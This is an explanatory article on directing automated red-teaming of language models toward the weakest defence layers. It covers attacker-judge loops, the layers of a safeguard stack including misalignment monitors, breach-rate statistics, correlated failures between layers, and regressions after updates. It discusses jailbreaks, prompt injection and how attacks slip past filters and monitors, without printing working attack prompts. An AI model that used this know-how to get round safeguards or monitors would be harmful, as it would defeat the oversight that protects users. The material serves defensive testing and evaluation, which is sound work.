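# Directing automated red-teaming toward the weakest defences

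## What it means to direct automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before a hostile person does. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming language models, uses the definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. At first people wrote the attacks by hand. In automated red-teaming, an AI model writes them and can produce hundreds of thousands of tests for the price of the computing time.

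Nobody can run every test that a red-teaming model could write, so a campaign needs a way to choose among them. Undirected testing picks tests at random or works through a fixed list. Directed testing uses earlier results to estimate where the defences are weak, or are becoming weaker, and aims the next tests there.

### The loop

An automated campaign repeats a short cycle. An attacker model writes a test, which may be a single prompt, a whole conversation, or a passage hidden in a web page that the system under test will read. The target, which is the AI system and the defences around it, responds. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, another language model, or something much simpler. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a few lines of code that check whether a reply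 contains a social security number. A selection rule may then use the judge's score to choose the next test. The cycle can also run without a selection rule, but then the results of earlier tests don't influence later ones.

Feedback can improve a single attack while the attacker is still writing it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained to use feedback in this way. The attacker saves a draft to a file, submits it to the target through a tool, receives the target's response and the judges' feedback, then edits the file and tries again. It submits a final version when it judges the draft good enough or runs out of time. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules of the exercise, for instance by altering something a real outsider could not reach. The team also gave an untrained attacker the same number of queries for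 either independent attempts or successive revisions. Revision succeeded more often, especially when the number of queries was large.

Feedback can also be used to choose what to attack next. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a memory of how often each combination of attacks has worked, how many queries it took and how often the system has used it. A language model uses this memory to pick an attack for the next test case. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the system succeeded in 82% of cases against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for the best competing system. Against GPT-4o, a competing system did better, with 76% to AutoRedTeamer's 69%. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much the memory contributed. Directed testing is mainly about choosing what to attack next, although most real campaigns also involve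 revising the attacks.

### Defence layers and what each one sees

A deployed chatbot rarely depends on one defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of defence around a single model. The table also includes the input filter, a common component that *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) discusses from the viewpoint of industrial practitioners.

| Layer | What it sees | What it can do |
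|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The prompt, before the model runs | Block the prompt |
| Trained refusals | Everything in the model's context, including documents and tool results | Decline, or answer safely |
| Activation classifier | Numerical activity inside the model as it generates | Pause the output while a separate check runs |
| Topical classifier | Messages in the conversation | Pass sensitive content to a slower monitor |
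| Safety reasoner | Content that the faster classifiers flagged | Block the response |
| Misalignment monitor | An agent's written reasoning and actions, with the conversation's inputs and outputs | Pause or end the conversation |
| Account enforcement | Signals from an account's behaviour over time | Start a review or act against the account |

The middle column matters most to a tester because every layer misses something. An input filter checks the prompt without the answer, so it has to classify prompts by the intention behind them. Rawat and colleagues point out that this makes it more restrictive than a check that looks only for attacks that worked. A check on single messages is unlikely to catch a user who splits a harmful project into steps that each look permissible, perhaps across several accounts, a case OpenAI includes in its threat model. The misalignment monitor runs alongside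 the agent's work, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

The same model can also have different defences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one underlying model with different levels of safeguards. A failure rate for "the model" is ambiguous unless the tester states which layers of defence were active. OpenAI, for example, runs its standard jailbreak evaluations (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) on the bare model, and notes that they measure only one layer.

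### What testers count

Testers usually divide the space of possible tests into compartments called cells, such as fraud requests that use role-play. The test budget is the number of tests, tokens or dollars the campaign may use.

The breach rate belongs to one layer: it is the share of tests in a stated set that get past it. The attack success rate (ASR) belongs to the whole target. If the judge returns 1 for a failure of the target and 0 otherwise, then over N tests

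ASR = (sum of the judge's N scores) / N.

Zhou and colleagues define it this way, but others use the name for different quantities. In their experiment on revision, Wallace and colleagues counted the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's public announcement of the same system, includes a chart that averages over all attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time scores 1% on that average, but if tried 15 times independently, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, add that an ASR varies between sessions and means little if the tests do not suit the application, as when a tester sends a banking chatbot questions unrelated to banking.

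Neither rate shows whether the failures differ from one another. A failure is distinct if, under a stated rule, it differs from those already found, so twenty paraphrases of one successful prompt count as one failure.

### One budget, two plans

In this example, a target has three layers and the testers have a budget of 1,000 tests. They can test each layer separately, using tests written for it. The breach rates below are invented, and the testers do not know them at the start. Under the undirected plan, they split the budget evenly. Under the directed plan, they run 100 tests on each layer, then use the remaining 700 on whichever layer they breached most often.

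| Layer | True breach rate | Even plan: tests | Expected breaches | Directed plan: tests | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 10% | 334 | 33 | 800 | 80 |
| Trained refusals | 2% | 333 | 7 | 100 | 2 |
| Output classifier | 1% | 333 | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 43 | 1,000 | 83 |

The directed plan yields almost twice as many breaches.

Testing the layers one at a time makes failures easier to find, because a harmful exchange has to get past all three. If the layers failed independently, that would happen in 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.01 of cases, or 2 in 100,000, and 1,000 tests of the whole target would almost certainly show no failure. A selection rule would then have nothing to learn from. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a similar procedure in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which is to evaluate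 the components separately and then combine the results. Combining them is hard because layers seldom fail independently, and an attack that gets past one may be the kind that gets past the next. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to weaken that correlation.

### Three goals, three allocations

Whether 83 breaches are better than 43 depends on what the campaign is for.

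The goal of some campaigns is to find any failure as fast as possible. In the example, the fastest way is to concentrate on the weakest layer. A tester who already knew that this was the input filter would need 10 tests on average for a first breach, compared with about 23 when picking a layer at random each time and 100 when testing only the output classifier. AISI similarly measures how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many prohibited requests. Computer Weekly reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Rawat and colleagues observe that academic red-teaming often stops at the first success, and argue that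 this is not enough in industry, where practitioners expect some attack to succeed.

A developer who wants to repair the system needs many distinct failures, and for this purpose the even plan does better than the directed plan. Suppose that all the input filter's breaches come from five underlying faults, equally common, while every breach of the other two layers is a separate fault. The even plan's 33 breaches of the filter will almost certainly reveal all five faults, and its other 10 breaches bring the total to about 15. The directed plan finds the same five faults many times over, plus about three more. It therefore produces nearly twice as many breaches as the even plan but about half as many distinct failures. A selection rule for repair has to give less credit for repeats, and the campaign has to measure its coverage of the cells.

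The third goal is to estimate how often failures occur. For the same target, pooling the results gives a breach rate of 4.3% under the even plan and 8.3% under the directed plan. Neither figure is the breach rate in real use, which depends on how often people attempt each kind of attack. The separate figures for each layer are still usable, but if a layer has a 1% breach rate, 100 tests have a 37% chance of showing no breaches, compared with about 4% for 333 tests. The directed plan could therefore easily make the output classifier look perfect. Failure rates from directed tests need correction before anyone reports them.

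A campaign built for estimation sends tests where uncertainty is large, which is often not where failures are common. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that does this for AI evaluations in general. It tracks the range within which a model's true score plausibly lies and stops sampling when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the evaluation runs to its full planned length. *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch's paper behind the tool, explains that every item stays eligible for sampling. In AISI's trials, optstop cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the score estimates. Those trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics problems and writing tasks, so the reduction may not carry over to red-teaming. AISI made optstop more cautious when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because finding one rare success can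 be the purpose of the test. Success rates against well-defended layers are often that low.

Most campaigns have more than one of these goals, and some selection rules compromise between them. Thompson sampling, for example, draws a plausible failure rate for each option, based on the current uncertainty about that rate, and tests the option with the highest draw.

### Early history

In February 2022, Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published the first large demonstration of model-written red-teaming. They used one copy of the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model, and a smaller classifier to judge whether the replies were offensive. They began without direction, sampling half a million questions from a one-line prompt. The classifier judged 3.7% of the replies offensive, a total of 18,444 failures.

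The team then used those failures to steer the next round. One method placed five earlier questions in the attacker's prompt as examples, sampled with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's estimate that the reply was offensive and T was set at 0.1. At that setting, the attacker was about 3,000 times as likely to receive a question scored 0.9 as one scored 0.1. The new questions drew more offensive replies and stayed about as varied as before. A second method, reinforcement learning, rewarded the attacker for each offensive reply. Its strongest version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". This method had the highest ASR in the study, but because its questions kept to one theme, it was poorly suited to a developer who wanted a list of different faults.

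Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) described a manual counterpart, in which 324 crowdworkers wrote 38,961 attacks against Anthropic's models. The workers chose their own topics, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Of the twelve combinations of model size and safety method tested, one received 46% of the attacks because the team needed that data to train a model that scores harmfulness. The workers' habits and the project's other needs determined how the attacks were distributed, without any estimate of where the models were weakest.

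Perez and colleagues also compared their generated questions with an earlier set written by paid human adversaries. They found that 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the undirected model-written ones, and concluded that manual and automated red-teaming complement each other.

### Current practice

By 2026 automated attackers were in routine use. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes red-teamers at AISI who responded to a refusal by sending thousands of automated prompts until the system complied. OpenAI's GPT-Red automates prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. In a replica of an earlier public contest, it found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI now uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models as well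 as to test them.

OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, combines fixed and adaptive tests. The fixed test is a list of adversarial prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. Half come from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data, to check that Astra has not just learned the habits of a single opponent. Older models do worse on this list, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from how the list was made. The adaptive test uses attackers that change strategy over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it stays safe in all n.

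OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a replay of every jailbreak from earlier testing periods, and a new wave of automated attacks, against the model and its safeguards together. In cybersecurity, according to the system card, neither the replayed jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks produced a working exploit on the benchmark that OpenAI used. Searches for new techniques did find further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. The difference can't be credited to direction alone, because much of the internal red-teaming had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and it used a lot of computation. One measured portion took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the tested model's own computation.

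OpenAI also engaged four private red-teaming organisations, none of which found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The testers used a special interface that gave feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguard stack, whereas ordinary users learn only that a request failed. A tester who knows which stage stopped each attack can start to work out a breach rate for every layer.

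## Estimating how weak each defence layer is

A log of which stage stopped each attack covers only one layer per test. If the input filter blocks a prompt, the log doesn't show whether the model would have refused it or the output classifier would have caught the answer. To estimate a breach rate for every layer, testers need all the layers' verdicts on every test, including those from layers the test would not have reached in normal use.

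### Recording every verdict

Suppose a target has an input filter and an output classifier, and the testers run 1,000 attacks. The filter lets 100 through, and the classifier misses 40 of those. If logging stops at the first block, the classifier's measured breach rate is 40%. If the testers also run the classifier on the other 900 exchanges, they may find that it misses only 60 of them, for a total of 100 misses in 1,000, or 10%. Both figures are correct, but the 40% covers only attacks that pass the filter. From that figure alone, a tester can't tell whether the classifier is poor in general or whether the two layers tend to miss the same attacks.

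In production, most exchanges never reach the later layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built around Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe that uses little compute checks every exchange by reading the model's internal activity, and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month of real traffic it passed on about 5.5%, so an ordinary log would have no verdict from the larger classifier for the other 94.5%.

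Layers that only return a verdict are easy to log in full, because testers can switch off blocking and run them all on the same text. For an output classifier, testers let the model answer prompts that an earlier filter would have stopped. Layers that change the text, such as a system prompt that reminds the model of its safety rules, need one run with the layer and one without, because they alter what every later layer receives.

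In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) test a defence that adds safety instructions to each prompt, then has the model review its own response and replace a harmful one with a refusal. They saved and judged the responses that the review suppressed, which let them estimate how well the instructions worked without it. On a fixed set of 300 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, attacks would have succeeded 18.3% of the time with the instructions alone, compared with 9.7% with the review in place.

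Several details can spoil the record:

- **Credit for only one layer.** *ChannelGuard* (2026), a paper on defending systems of several AI agents, sorts each stored run into one of six outcomes, and the first match wins. If both the application's own gate and the model provider's filter act on a run, only the gate gets the credit. This is reasonable for explaining outcomes, but it can't supply breach rates.
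- **Verdicts other than block and allow.** Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One of them, a language model, sent 47 of 560 dangerous actions to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if review counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not. Testers should store the raw verdict and apply the rule afterwards.
- **Changes of version.** In the same study, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches for one layer with a different model version from the one requested.
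- **Reading errors.** *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reports a block rate of zero for a guard that in fact blocked almost everything, because the script read the verdict from the wrong position in the guard's output.

The log should also show what the system did with each verdict. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (*Deletion Is Not Substitution*, 2026) recorded 51 fields for each of 25,000 prompts sent through a four-tier gateway that screens an agent's tool calls. Its last tier, a neural classifier, received 7,453 borderline prompts. Switching that tier off changed 12, 135 or 674 decisions, depending on what the gateway did with the prompts the tier would have handled. They then kept the tier on but forced its verdict to a constant, which showed that its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions. The gateway blocked nearly all the other borderline prompts whatever the tier returned. Switching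 a layer off and counting the extra failures is therefore a poor substitute for logging it, because the count depends on how the system handles the prompts that layer would have judged.

### From counts to a breach rate

If a layer has stopped all ten attacks tested against it, dividing breaches by tests gives an estimated breach rate of zero, but ten tests are far too few to justify that estimate. The usual error bar doesn't show this uncertainty, because its width is calculated from the estimated rate and is zero when that rate is zero.

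A better method is to keep a probability distribution over the possible breach rates. The Beta distribution suits yes-or-no results because updating it takes only counting. It has two parameters, and Beta(1, 1) treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each breach adds one to the first parameter and each successful block adds one to the second. After b breaches in n tests,

breach rate ~ Beta(1 + b, 1 + n − b), with mean (1 + b) / (2 + n).

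*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. It also recommends the Wilson interval, a standard formula that avoids the problem at zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) later tested such methods. With 15 yes-or-no items, Wilson intervals contained the true rate about 96% of the time, compared with only 69% for intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data.

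The table compares two layers, one tested heavily and one hardly at all.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches / tests | 3 / 200 | 0 / 10 |
| Observed rate | 1.5% | 0% |
| Distribution | Beta(4, 198) | Beta(1, 11) |
| Mean | 0.020 | 0.083 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The breach rate has a 95% probability of being below the upper bound. Layer B has no observed breaches, but its estimated mean is four times Layer A's, and its true rate could plausibly be above 20%. Layer B may therefore be the one to test next.

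Ten clean tests provide little evidence that a layer's failure rate is low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for weighing clean results. The odds that the rate is q₁ rather than a lower q₀ are multiplied by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ after n clean tests. For ten tests and rates of 10% and 5%, this factor is 0.58, so the higher rate remains quite plausible. It takes 458 clean tests to reduce the odds of a 1% rate over a 0.5% rate by a factor of ten.

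However, Layer B's mean comes mostly from the starting distribution rather than its ten tests. Beta(1, 1) has a mean of 50%, which is far too pessimistic for most deployed layers. If earlier campaigns suggest a rate near 1% and the testers start from Beta(1, 99) instead, the means become 0.013 for Layer A and 0.009 for Layer B, so the order reverses. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a similar method for language-model evaluations in general, allows the starting distribution to include earlier evidence when that is justified. A starting distribution based on an older version of the layer, or on a different kind of attack, can hide a new weakness, so it should carry the weight of only a few tests.

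The testers keep a separate distribution for each layer in each cell. Ten risk categories and ten attack styles make 100 cells, so 1,000 tests average only ten per cell, and a small sample like Layer B's is typical. Full logging helps because each test then updates the distributions for all the layers.

The Beta calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If 200 tests consist of ten rewordings each of 20 prompts, and rewordings nearly always have the same outcome, they provide an amount of evidence closer to that of 20 independent tests than 200. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş grouped near-copies among their 25,000 prompts, which left 21,807 groups, and used these groups to calculate uncertainty. The counts also go out of date when a layer changes, and they include any mistakes the judge makes.

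### When two layers fail together

Because layers seldom fail independently, their separate breach rates don't determine how often the target fails. For two layers that receive the same input, with breach rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the layers fail independently, and positive if an attack that gets past one is more likely than average to get past the other.

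With breach rates of 0.10 and 0.20, independent layers fail together on 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 of attacks. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, raising the joint rate to 0.08. The first layer alone lets through 0.10 of attacks. The second layer stops four-fifths of those if the layers are independent, but only one-fifth if ρ is 0.5. The correlation for this pair can't exceed about 0.67, where every attack that beats the first layer also beats the second, and the second adds no protection.

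Yang's measurements show both situations. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models that judged each proposed action. On 560 actions that the system should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one of the language models missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.4% of the time, and the measured figure was 1.3%. Two language models that each missed 10.5% would have both missed 1.1% of the actions if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The rules added protection because their misses had little to do with the language models' misses, not because they were especially accurate. They missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions outside their usual scope.

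Layers might fail together because they are built from the same model family, or because the input and output classifiers both fail to parse the same language, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). Using layers with different mechanisms can help. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the scores of their internal probe and an external classifier were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

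A large overlap between failures can still be misleading. Bayoumi and colleagues gave an attacker model up to ten attempts at each request, and found that 73% of the requests that defeated one prompt-based defence on Qwen also defeated another. They take this as evidence that the two defences share a failure mode. But the second defence failed on 60% of all requests, so the overlap would have been about 60% even if the failures were independent.

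With a complete log, testers can count joint failures directly and keep a Beta distribution for them too. They can also calculate the joint failure rate by multiplying conditional rates. In the opening example, the filter passes 10% of attacks and the classifier misses 40% of those, so 4% get past both. If the layers failed independently, only 1% would. This method extends to longer chains if each new rate covers only the attacks that got past all the earlier layers. Correlations between pairs of layers are not enough for longer chains because they don't determine how often three or more layers fail at once.

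### Seven safeguards measured in three ways

Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) is the most thorough study of correlated failures in layered jailbreak defences. They put seven safeguards around two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat, and attacked them with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The main attack was a genetic search, which combines and mutates prompts over many generations and keeps the most successful. They ran it against each safeguard separately, three times with different random seeds. In a second attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts.

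Their central point is that people often confuse three quantities:

1. **Shared vulnerable behaviours.** If an attacker adapts to each safeguard separately, do the same harmful requests succeed? The prompts differ from one safeguard to the next.
2. **Failure on the same prompt.** If every safeguard receives an identical prompt, do they fail together? The joint-failure formula describes this quantity.
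3. **Failure of the assembled stack.** How often does an attacker succeed against all the safeguards running in sequence?

None of these can replace another. For example, two safeguards might both be vulnerable on the same request, but only to different prompts, so neither prompt would get past both safeguards.

The table gives results for Vicuna. Each success rate is measured over 300 attempts against the model with only one safeguard in place. The last column is from a separate test in which every safeguard received the same 800 prompts from the genetic searches.

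| Safeguard | How it works | Success, genetic search | Success, attacker model | Blocked, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 0 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% | 0 |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks text with unusual surface statistics | 74% | 24% | 7 |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activity in the model's early layers | 75% | 21% | 0 |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activity in a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 30 |
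| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a system prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | Does not block |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 65% | 19% | Does not block |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and responses with a separate model | 3% | 19% | 786 |

Some harmful requests are easy to get answered whatever the defence, and others are hard. This alone makes any two safeguards appear to fail together. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore repeated the same attack against undefended Vicuna and measured how closely the runs agreed on which requests succeeded. The correlation averaged 0.620 across three pairs of runs, ranging from 0.564 to 0.658.

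Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because only five of the fifteen pairs exceeded the control, by at most 0.026, which is well within the control's own spread. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards were not independent, but the study does not establish that their agreement came from similarities between particular safeguards.

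Four of the seven safeguards blocked almost none of the 800 shared prompts, so the user received the model's own response as if there were no safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither had any effect. This was obvious from the undefended model's results on the same prompts, so a complete log should include those results.

The undefended results also help catch the opposite mistake, overestimating a layer's strength. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so it hardly changed which attacks succeeded. Its 36% breach rate alone would have made it look moderately useful.

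**The assembled stack.** With all seven safeguards in place, attacks on Vicuna succeeded only 2% of the time, almost entirely because of the guard model, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six as a stack. They predicted its failure rate from the single-safeguard runs by counting the requests that had succeeded against all six. They predicted 47%, but 57% of attacks on the actual stack succeeded. The best of the six safeguards had let 65% succeed on its own, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points. Multiplying the six separate rates, as if they were independent, would have predicted about 14%.

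They attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards, since some of them change the text that others receive. Chance in the search probably explains part of the gap. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on about 74% of requests, and with a correlation of 0.62 the joint-failure formula gives an overlap of about 67%. That is seven points below either run's success rate, even though there are no safeguards to interact. Whatever the cause, estimates based on the overlap between separate results made the stack look safer than it was. On Llama-2, the predicted rate for the six-safeguard stack was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%.

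The guard model let 3% of attacks succeed under the genetic search and 19% under the attacker model. The attacker model had a much smaller budget, with a median of 24 candidate prompts per request compared with 720. This explains why it did worse against most safeguards, but not why it did better against the guard. It succeeded 22% of the time without any defence, so the guard stopped few of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The refusal-priming prompt made no difference to the genetic search, but under the attacker model it had the lowest attack success rate of any safeguard, at 7%.

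Results also varied by target model. On identical prompts taken from the undefended search, the perturbation aggregator cut the success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 54%, but on Llama-2 the rate was 15% without it and 17% with it.

### How far these results reach

The main limitation is that both target models date from 2023, have about seven billion parameters, and are far weaker than the systems companies deploy in 2026. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as their main target because it fails often, and a correlation between failures can't be measured without failures. On Llama-2, where without defences the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, the control varied from 0.171 to 0.504 between pairs of runs, too widely to serve as a baseline.

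The study also covers only single-turn jailbreaks, one set of 100 requests and one version of each attack. The comparison on identical prompts comes from a single run. Several of the safeguards that did nothing had thresholds set to block just 1% of ordinary instructions, and stricter thresholds might have blocked more attacks. Neither the 57% nor the ranking of the safeguards can be assumed to hold for a current product.

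Newer studies only partly fill this gap. Bayoumi and colleagues used somewhat newer models, but only ones with seven or eight billion parameters. Yang tested recent language models as judges, but not against an attacker who adapted to them. Cunningham and colleagues tested a production-grade system against people trying to break it, and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. That is too few failures to measure how the system's layers fail together under its hardest attacks. This correlation matters most when defences are good, but it is easiest to measure when they are poor because there are more failures to study.

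### Which weakness matters

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's results, the guard model's breach rate was 3% or 19% depending on the attacker, so it is not a fixed property. Kaur makes the same point about failure rates in general, which depend on the procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model. Testers should therefore keep a separate estimate for each combination of layer, attack class and target, and when any of these changes, they should treat the old figure as a prior at most.

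The layer with the highest breach rate may also be the wrong place to look for failures of the whole target. Consider two attack styles against a filter and a classifier, with invented rates:

| | Filter breach rate | Classifier breach rate | Correlation | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style X | 40% | 1% | 0 | 0.4% |
| Style Y | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |

The target fails almost 14 times as often under style Y as under style X, although neither layer looks especially weak under style Y. A tester who followed breach rates alone would spend the budget on the filter under style X, because it is the largest single weakness.

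Improving the weakest layer can be just as unhelpful. Yang found that an extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any combination of three language models had missed. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced the last tier of their gateway with a much stronger classifier and saw almost no change, because the tier's position gave it little influence.

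Sometimes the weakest component is where the system fails. The first version of Bayoumi and colleagues' defence used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The prompts it cleared received no further defence, so no other layer could make up for its mistakes.

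A tester therefore needs to estimate, for each cell, both the breach rate of each layer and the failure rate of the full stack. The breach rates show what to repair, and the failure rate shows whether those weaknesses combine into a real failure. Some of the budget has to go to attacks on the full stack, even if most of them find nothing, because results from separate layers can't be relied on to predict whether the full stack will fail.

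## Telling a weakening layer from a changed attacker or a mistaken judge

A layer's measured breach rate could rise from 2% to 4% between two campaigns for several reasons. The layer may have weakened. The attacker model may have improved, for example by learning from the first campaign. The second campaign may have included more attacks of a kind that the layer never stopped well. Or the judge may have changed so that it now fails responses it used to accept.

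Directed testing changes the mix of attacks by design. Suppose a layer lets through 1% of role-play attacks and 5% of persuasion attacks. With equal numbers of each, its breach rate is 3%. If the selection rule then sends 80% of the tests to persuasion, the rate rises to 4.2%, although the layer is no weaker.

Several causes can also be present at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 points in version 0.5. It warns that the lower figure is not direct evidence of safer models, because the two versions used different models, prompts, attacks and judges.

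### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause, testers need a fixed panel, which is a set of tests they rerun unchanged at intervals. They also need a frozen attacker and a frozen judge, each with the same model version, instructions and settings as before. They can then make four comparisons.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new target on the fixed panel | Prompts and judge | The target |
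| Old and new attacker against the old target | Target, requests, number of attempts and judge | The attacker |
| Old and new judge on stored responses | Responses | The judge |
| Raw rates and rates reweighted to one mix of cells | Results within each cell | The mix of tests |

The second comparison requires a saved copy of the old target, which outside testers rarely have. The third takes little work if the log includes full responses.

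If a panel contains only attacks that succeeded before, its breach rate will fall on the next run even if nothing has changed, because some of those attacks worked by luck. Testers should also include attacks that failed, and take the baseline from a fresh run on the old target.

Stored prompts also can't reveal a weakness to attacks that nobody had written when the panel was made. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, therefore recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. For the persistent set, it proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changed:

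D = Pr[outcome under the old version ≠ outcome under the new version].

This can reveal changes that cancel out in the total. If an update fixes 3% of cases and breaks another 3%, the breach rate stays the same but D is 6%.

The target's settings have to stay fixed too. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes tests of seven models against three attacks under different operating instructions, such as a request to use a casual tone. In 18 of the 21 model-attack combinations, at least one set of instructions gave a higher ASR than the default.

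A model's reasoning setting can almost completely hide a change in its behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical answers, some of them subtly harmful, then asked it questions about whether it would seek more resources or access than its task needed. In the default setting, with step-by-step reasoning on, the share of well-behaved replies was 1.2 points lower when 75% of the training answers were harmful than when all were correct, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. A panel run only in the default setting would have missed this, so testers should run it in every setting that operators can choose.

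### Safeguards that weakened after an update

Several 2026 studies measured a safeguard before and after a change, with varying degrees of control. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) has the most direct test of a single layer. It tested WildGuard, a model that other systems use as a safety filter, before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions that was not meant to alter safety.

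In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent 726 adversarial prompts to four commercial models and later to their successors, and had people rate the responses. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests to compare Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

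| Study | Change | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Safety Geometry Collapses* | WildGuard, fine-tuned | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Franco | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Ford and colleagues | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Ford and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Ford and colleagues | Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Ford and colleagues | Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

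WildGuard got worse in 14 of 22 categories. The largest increase, 30 points, was for malware and hacking.

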